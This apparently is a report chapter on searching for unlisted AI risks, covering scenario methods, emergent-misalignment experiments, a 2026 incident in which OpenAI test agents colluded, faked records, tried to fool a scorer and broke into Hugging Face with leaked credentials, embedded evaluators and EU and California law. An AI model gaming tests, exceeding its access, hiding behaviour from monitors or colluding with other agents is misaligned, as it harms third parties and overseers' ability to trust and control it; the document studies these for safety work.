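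Searches for new threats tend to start from whatever frightened people most recently. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios for national emergency planning. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit for Congress, found that 12 of them were terrorist events and the other three were a pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Over four years, the Department of Homeland Security gave state and local governments $11.3 billion, mostly to prepare for terrorism, and local emergency workers told the auditors that this was too much emphasis on terrorism.

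Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast weeks after the audit came out and, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009), "highlighted gaps in preparedness for a catastrophic disaster". The planners' scenarios had included a hurricane, so they had not overlooked the danger. How much the emphasis on terrorism mattered is less clear, and Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue about it for years. In its defence, the department said it had never ranked the scenarios by risk and had used them only to work out which skills emergency workers need. That is a fair answer for skills such as search and rescue, which are much the same after a bomb and an earthquake, but it doesn't help someone using the list to find out what might go wrong.

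An auditor can check for this bias by noting the real event each scenario most resembles. If most of them resemble the same event, the team has been describing the last crisis. A list of AI dangers written in late 2026 would probably include many scenarios in which agents break out of tests, after the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

### OpenAI's open call

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) said it would track four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continually for "unknown-unknowns". Its Preparedness team would follow outside research, monitor misuse, and report every month to an advisory group, company leaders and the board. To add a category, a team had to submit draft wording with the evidence for and against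 it. The leaders would then decide, and the board could overrule them.

This gave a strange idea a route to becoming official policy, which few search exercises offer. The search method was much vaguer. Following research and monitoring misuse will mostly reveal dangers that somebody outside the company has already described or caused.

OpenAI also asked the public to describe catastrophic misuses of AI that were unusual but still plausible, and offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of damage and clarity. It published the titles of nine winning entries, including ones about setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies, tampering with patients' medical doses,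 and stopping people from getting medical care.

Without the full entries, outsiders can't tell how new the mechanisms were. Several of the titles would fit under cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracked. None describes an AI system acting on its own, which is unsurprising because the challenge was about misuse.

Roughly 70% of entrants to OpenAI's challenge wrote about persuasion, such as online radicalisation and political influence. OpenAI had put persuasion first in the list of risks that accompanied the challenge, so many entrants may simply have elaborated on its example. (OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025.) OpenAI reported that the exercise brought up new types of risk, but did not say which. An organiser looking for new risks would do better to publish the existing categories and reject any entry that fits one of them.

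### Writing a scenario that others can use

Touzet and colleagues write that a well-formed scenario in formal risk modelling specifies five things. The table applies them to an invented example based on a real failure that Casper and Mindermann recount. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that an updated model had become so agreeable that it endorsed some users' harmful behaviour.

| What to name | Invented example |
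|---|---|
| The initial hazard | An update makes a model more likely to agree with what its user already thinks |
| The conditions that must hold | 300 hospitals use the model to summarise patients' notes |
| The events, in order | One doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, the summary leaves out the evidence against it, and the next doctor reads only the summary |
| The safeguards that might fail | A pharmacist or a blood test could reveal the error, but the deaths look like ordinary misdiagnoses |
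| The final harm | Patients die of the wrong treatment before anyone withdraws the update |

Carpenter and colleagues add that a scenario must include every necessary step. "The AI takes control of the hospitals" fails this requirement because it leaves out several steps. To be useful to planners, a scenario also needs at least one point at which somebody could have prevented the harm by acting differently. In the hospital example, staff could compare a sample of summaries with the original notes every week.

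### Varying it

A single scenario covers a very small part of what could happen, so the team changes one feature at a time. Touzet and colleagues describe Chin's proposal to characterise AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent, competence and reach. Without intent, the Atlanta bomb becomes an accident with the same material. Such an accident happened in 1987, when scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a caesium-137 source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died.

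Changing the intent in the hospital scenario gives a version in which an attacker plants the flaw. Changing the model's competence gives one in which the model is so reliable that young doctors never learn to diagnose without it. If the model later became unavailable, their dependence on it could do more damage than the original flaw.

Varying the reach shows whether a scenario could become a catastrophe at all. Suppose the flawed update affects 2 million patients, causes an extra misdiagnosis in 1 of every 200, and kills 1 in 20 of those:

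2,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 500 deaths

At those rates, the mechanism would have to affect 4 billion patients to kill a million people. Adding hospitals alone won't reach that number, so the team should change something else or stop treating the mechanism as a candidate for catastrophe.

Engineers in chemical plants have long used a more mechanical method called a hazard and operability study. They combine each feature of a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For an AI agent, the features might be its speed, its permissions, the number of copies and the amount of human review. These three words and four features give 12 prompts. Some, such as "no human review", raise obvious worries, while a less obvious one, "less speed", might lead someone to ask what would happen if an agent deliberately delayed a security fix. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods were meant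 for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose AI lacks.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) builds scenarios of whole futures rather than single accidents. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how it did this in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing the implausible or incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 combinations. GO-Science still describes only five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and most harms are contained, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task.

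These scenarios are good for testing whether a policy would survive in a very different world, but much less useful for finding mechanisms. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes the AI systems in "Take-Off" as having "concealed goals to resist control and gain influence", which leaves out most of the steps that would lead to harm. GO-Science encourages departments to fill in such gaps by asking what each future would mean for their own work. A health department could start from "Take-Off" and write the hospital scenario.

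The method is also weak at the stage where people discard combinations. Some of the 19 that GO-Science removed in 2023 were surely contradictory, but others may have seemed "implausible" only because nobody in the room had thought of a way for them to happen. An easy safeguard would be to keep the discarded combinations and ask a different group to make a case for each.

### Letting others attack it

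The next step is to give the scenario to people who know the setting and want to prove it wrong. A hospital pharmacist might point out that dangerous doses trigger an alarm regardless of what is in the summary. The writers then have to either explain why the alarm would fail or drop that part of the scenario.

A fault tree keeps this argument orderly. It starts with the harm and works backwards, joining causes with AND if all are necessary and OR if any one would do:

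Wrong treatment = misleading summary AND doctor relies on it AND (no test OR test result misread)

The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here there are two, one without a test and one with a misread result. Fault trees are especially useful for unspecified risks because they can include "misleading summary" without explaining why the model misled anyone, and the analyst can still find out which safeguards would contain the failure.

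Treating the safeguards as independent is dangerous. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a laboratory each miss an error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same AI summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the chance that all three miss one could be close to one in ten. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

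They also warn against using a safety case to search for unknown mechanisms. A safety case is a company's structured argument that its system is safe. Its writers look for enough evidence to support that conclusion and don't need to map every way the system could fail, and a persuasive argument can hide failures that nobody examined. People searching for unknown mechanisms should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

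Testers can try some steps of a scenario on a real model. If they find that the model leaves contrary evidence out of its summaries, the scenario becomes much more credible. Finding no such omissions would be much weaker evidence against it, because testers can miss failures. Casper and Mindermann cite one large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products already on sale or in use.

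Nuclear engineers and flight-control designers routinely analyse accidents that have not yet happened. Casper and Mindermann write that such methods also mattered in the debates about smoking and the ozone layer, but are not yet widely used for AI.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

People who have spent weeks on a story are poor judges of how likely it is. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability, although every flood that fits the second description also fits the first. The earthquake supplied a cause, which made the flood easier to picture.

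Dark speculation depends on this kind of detail, so the underwriters have to be independent of the writers. Carpenter and colleagues are especially concerned about "red line" events, which are bad enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology. In their model, one exaggerated estimate is most likely to cause an unjustified ban early on, when the regulator has few other scenarios to compare it with.

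Even with separation, underwriters who know insurance but not AI may miss what is wrong with a story, and if both groups have read the same alarming essays, they will share the same mistakes. The underwriters also need to know whether they are estimating one exact event or a class of events. The chance of a radioactive bomb at one street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero, but they can usefully estimate the frequency of such bombs in the centres of large American cities. The loss they use must then be typical of those cities too.

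An agency can test its underwriters for the bias that Tversky and Kahneman found by giving half of them the full scenario and the other half a one-line version that covers the same event and many others. If the full version gets the higher probability, the detail in the story is inflating the estimates.

### Publishing and stopping

Carpenter and colleagues propose publishing each scenario with its estimates so that others can prepare, but criminals can read it too. After the MegaSyn experiment, Urbina and colleagues wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Developers also train AI models on text from the internet, so a future model may learn in detail what its overseers expect it to try. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, but admit that this makes it harder to share and combine findings. Secrecy also prevents outsiders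 from noticing that 12 of 15 scenarios concern the same danger. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of event, the losses and the safeguards, and show the steps only to vetted reviewers.

Nobody has a satisfactory rule for when to stop searching. Carpenter and colleagues offer one in principle, which is to run another round as long as:

cost of writing + cost of underwriting ≤ gain in accuracy + gain in safeguards + value of keeping options open

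This is sound economics, but the gains depend on a scenario nobody has written yet. In practice, a team is likely to stop when its money runs out or its ideas start to repeat. Repetition could mean that few mechanisms remain to be found, or that the team is tired.

Using two teams helps to tell these apart. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed. Suppose one team finds 20 mechanisms and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's mechanisms. If it also found half of all the mechanisms, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so around five are missing.

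The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. With 14 mechanisms in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 21, the number the teams have already found, so the search would look finished. The second team should therefore include people with different backgrounds from the first, such as nurses and fraud investigators, instead of more AI researchers. Even then, as with estimates from an incident log, the estimate applies only to the system the teams studied.

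## Reading unexpected behaviour in AI systems as evidence

Sometimes nobody has to imagine a new mechanism, because a working AI system does something that wasn't on its developers' list. One such surprise is enough to prove that the list was incomplete. It may also reveal a mechanism, which testers can then look for in other systems. It doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow. How far it should raise anyone's estimate depends on how much likelier the surprise would be if AI were dangerous than if it were safe. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

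odds of danger afterwards = odds before × (chance of the surprise if dangerous ÷ chance of the surprise if safe)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a family of models could cause a catastrophe. A chatbot then gives a bizarre answer to a nonsense word. Oddities like this are common in any large model, so the official might expect one with 90% probability if the models are dangerous and 60% if they are safe. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.5, raises the 10% to only 14%. If the behaviour were ten times likelier in dangerous models, as secret sabotage might be, the 10% would rise to about 53%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the ratio, but debating it is more useful than debating how shocking the behaviour was.

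### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 short examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in one it advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they showed harmful aims or attitudes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

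Betley and colleagues then varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code had almost none when the user in the training examples asked for it for a class on computer security. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the misalignment, and the model seems to have picked up something about the intention behind them. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. About half of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

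Other groups soon produced the effect with different training data. In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a version closer to ordinary practice. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on exercises the company really used. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling it beforehand that cheating was acceptable in these exercises largely prevented the wider effect, much as the security-class explanation had in the experiment by Betley and colleagues.

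The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and that shifting towards a character who would write the bad examples is an easy way to fit them. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal pattern, the "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the change.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model learning the narrow task equally well while behaving better in general. They also found that activity inside a model before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. A result that surprised researchers in early 2025 was therefore partly predictable by mid-2026, and developers can now test for it.

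The experiments show that a small fault in training can change a model's behaviour far outside the area of the fault. This mechanism is real, and nobody had listed it in advance. But a model's writing about enslaving people is not evidence that it could do so, or that it would pursue the idea beyond one answer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking skill. An agent, an AI model that can run commands and work alone for hours or days, receives a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on this test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and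 a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the required way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these noticed it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and put a request for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

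The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by the intended method. They spent most of their later work trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but might help the rest learn something about the scorer.

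On 10 July an OpenAI agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and roughly 700 eventually joined the attack. Early on 12 July a large share stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

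The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which may not fully reflect what drives them. METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels closely. Agents could have more than one reason. By METR's count, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. So the break-in was mostly part of an attempt to cheat on a test.

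Many agents recognised that it was outside their task. One noted this but carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally held back on ethical grounds. When one that had gained access to someone's email asked the others whether it could write to a real researcher for data, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first complied. But in about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

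### What nobody had expected

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of them leaving notes for each other were perhaps garbled, and that they were after the answer keys. Cotra was also surprised by how readily agents sacrificed their own chances for the group and by their efforts to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records contained commands with faked results, although all the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials.

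Parts of this were visible earlier. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given administrator access, replaced the store, which wiped the old messages, and approved new runs on 7 July. However, the repair did not change the behaviour that had led agents to the flaw. The new agents could still leave messages, because this required only permission to install software, which they had. They were communicating again within about a day, and by 13 July they had administrator access again.

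Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. That is a personal impression with no scale to check it against, but the argument behind it is more useful. Cotra expects that within six months the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and eventually control systems that governments depend on.

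In Sienicki and Sienicki's three-level scheme, coordination among agents is now an observed mechanism, a hidden operation is a plausible extrapolation, and takeover is an existential outcome that needs its own argument. The incident gives limited support to the last two, because the agents rarely tried to hide from people and the attack faded when many of them stopped running. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. That is plausible for faking records, which they had begun to master, but nobody has yet seen agents fake records to fool investigators.

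### Where surprises come to light

Open-ended testing means giving a model some freedom and studying whatever it does, instead of scoring it against a list. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to look for cheating, and they describe its counts as lower bounds because it probably misses cases. In one hacking test that the testers had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

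In a later, more serious incident, agents that AISI was testing went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those controls are surely right, but the more tightly testers seal off a test, the less it resembles real use, so some surprises will appear only later.

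The timing of external tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

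Incident reports can cover what happens between tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically. For the worst cases, METR also wants an investigation, preferably by outsiders, into what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. The attack on Hugging Face would rate very high on the first scale and lower on the second, at least in terms of deceiving people.

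The log should also include near misses. The outage of 4 July did little lasting damage, but a reader who saw it logged alongside the message boards in May might have asked what the agents were doing with the software store. A log contains only what somebody noticed and was willing to write down, which limits any Good–Turing estimate based on it. The EU and California now require companies to report some serious incidents, but companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

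Agent logs are becoming difficult to read. Many of the records that METR received were millions of words long or more, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to search them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule it out.

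The newest channel is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The project will cover training and internal use as well as tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

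The Hugging Face investigation shows why the length of a visit matters. OpenAI and METR first planned on two days. Cotra says the team discovered the extent of the record-faking on its second-to-last day, after OpenAI had invited it back twice and supplied about four times as many records. With only the original visit, the investigators would probably have missed this finding, which was one of the five surprises.

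The terms evaluators accept mostly determine what they miss. METR's agreement excluded the questions that matter most for judging an unspecified risk: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

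NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI's programme is much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators because nobody forced OpenAI to give them access. Apollo Research has kept the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will need that explanation because a report of no problems means little unless they know what the evaluators were allowed to examine.

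### Models that suspect a test

Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the tests resemble real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 270 of them, it might have behaved better for that reason. The 30 clean results in which it gave no sign of suspicion are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The true rate may be higher still, since a model can treat something as a test without writing so in its reasoning.

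Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and were trying to defeat its scoring. A model might also behave worse in a test because it assumes that nothing in it is real, but this explanation fits the July attack poorly, since one agent described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact". To learn how suspicion affects behaviour, testers have to compare the same model with and without signs of a test, and those signs become harder to remove as models get better at spotting them.

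### A more ordinary reading

Sceptics can raise several objections to this evidence. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model on thousands of harmful examples, which no company would knowingly do with a product. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared software store. For the hacking test, it had also switched off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which may explain much of their apparent loyalty to one another. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description of a system that is simply trying very hard to complete its task. Another asks why OpenAI didn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection.

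Selection also distorts the evidence. Articles leave out the thousands of agents that launched that week and never used the message board, and METR's records cover only agents that did use it. The same thing happens within a single experiment. In the work on insecure code, the effect appeared at a rate of 20% on questions the researchers had picked and 6% on questions they had registered in advance, so the first figure alone would make it seem more than three times as common.

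Something with an ordinary explanation can still be harmful, as the ozone hole was. If a determined agent with a faulty task is enough to break into another company, that is worrying, because faulty tasks are common and companies are training agents to be more determined. The explanation does affect how to fix the behaviour and when to expect it. If impossible tasks caused the attack, agents with solvable tasks should rarely behave like this, and OpenAI or an embedded evaluator could check by running agents on both kinds of task in a properly sealed environment.

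Registering predictions in advance would help with selection bias. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, which is better evidence than a memory of having been surprised. Before each major test, evaluators could similarly write down which behaviours they expect, how often they expect each one, and how likely they think any other behaviour is. Cotra's list of wrong assumptions is candid and useful, but it would have been stronger evidence if the assumptions had been recorded before the investigation.

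A count of surprises for each model, with the amount of testing behind it, is also missing. Suppose testers record 12 unlisted behaviours in 40,000 hours with one model and 9 in 10,000 hours with its successor. The count fell, but the rate tripled from 0.3 to 0.9 per thousand hours. For the rates to be comparable, testers would have to define a surprise the same way and search equally hard each time. They should also report serious cases separately, so that one break-in isn't lost among a hundred strange replies.

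Such counts would also be a fair test of the sceptical reading, that broken tasks and leaky test environments explain most of the surprises. If that is right, the rate should fall once companies repair the tasks and environments, but if it keeps rising after the repairs, the sceptical reading will be much harder to defend.

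## Writing the risk into law and company policy

Companies have little reason to keep an honest count of how often their models behave unexpectedly unless a law or their own policy requires it. Anyone drafting such a law or policy has to decide how to refer to dangers that nobody has described yet.

A closed list of risks is the simpler choice. If a law names biological weapons and cyberattacks, developers know what to test for, and a court can check whether they did it. But the law doesn't cover a danger missing from the list until the legislature adds it, which can take years.

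The alternative is a duty to look for dangers, whatever they turn out to be. This covers far more, but a breach is hard to prove. Suppose a regulator accuses a company of not searching hard enough, and the company replies that it searched and found nothing. The regulator can't name a danger the company missed until something goes wrong, and by then hindsight makes almost any danger look obvious, so it is hard to judge whether the company should have found it.

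Workplace safety law handles this problem by checking how employers looked for risks instead of what they found. British employers must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to their staff, and an inspector can read it and judge whether a competent person would have done it that way. Inspectors can draw on having seen thousands of warehouses, but nobody has comparable experience of searches for unknown AI risks, so there is no ordinary standard to compare one with.

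The EU combined a list with a duty to search, while California and New York relied mainly on lists.

### The EU's safety chapter

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, or people's security, safety or health. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through companies that build products on a model. The definition does not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

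A code of practice fills in the Act's details. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025 and lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

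Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter as a sequence of steps. A company first identifies the systemic risks from its model (Measure 2.1). Four "specified" risks are always included:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- loss of control, or "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
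- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also run a separate process to identify other systemic risks. It starts with the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition, which Appendix 1 illustrates with examples ranging from major accidents to economic security and the concentration of power. It considers past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office, then examines the nature and likely sources of each candidate risk. Speed, irreversibility and the potential to set off chain reactions all count towards classifying a risk as systemic. The list of possible sources, which is explicitly non-exhaustive, includes models that collude with one another or fail to coordinate.

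Under Measure 2.2, the company writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. The scenarios only need an "appropriate" level of detail, so a company could reasonably cover an unspecified risk with a fault tree that leaves the first failure unexplained and shows what follows from it.

Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the closest the chapter comes to a search for unknown mechanisms, but the testing comes after risk identification, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of a risk already on the company's list. A company could therefore do all of it within the four specified risks. If testers find something strange outside those four, it can still be added to the list, because companies must use information about their models when they identify risks. Companies must also update their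 report to the AI Office when a model's tendencies change materially or a near miss undermines their case that the model is safe enough.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1). For each specified risk, it has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit them. This looser rule is sensible, since a company that had to measure every risk would be tempted to leave out the ones it couldn't measure. But it gives the AI Office much less to check.

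Every judgment must include a safety margin, which allows for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's ability, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the tests may understate the score by 10 percentage points, and better tools could add another 10, the company should set its limit at 30%. The drafters did not say how large the margin should be, and if a risk has no scale, it is unclear what the company would subtract the margin from. However, the company must also include a margin when it judges whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. That margin would be a good place to allow for dangers the company has failed to identify, and the AI Office could ask to see that allowance.

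Signatories may proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). They must also describe to the AI Office how they searched for unlisted risks, so officials can at least identify a cursory search.

These provisions are weakened by an exemption that lets a company skip some of the work, such as giving outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different scenario, the model's benchmark scores are no higher than the older one's, and the company knows of no difference likely to raise the risk. In the experiments on insecure code, a small amount of training made a model hostile without making it more capable, so a company that hadn't noticed such a change could claim the exemption in good faith.

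### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Models already on the market have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

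The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which include assessing those risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention. The Commission is looking at the attack on Hugging Face and at an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Those topics do not include a search for unlisted risks, although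 the Article 55 questions may cover it.

By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and it had not announced a fine.

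The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it doesn't. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The answer matters more for unspecified risks than for listed ones, because surprises often appear first in testing, as the Hugging Face attack did, and sometimes in a model the company never plans to release. Signatories of the code agreed to manage risk over a model's whole life, including development, but the code is voluntary and can't broaden what the Act covers.

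### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, covers "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

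- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from using their models internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million.

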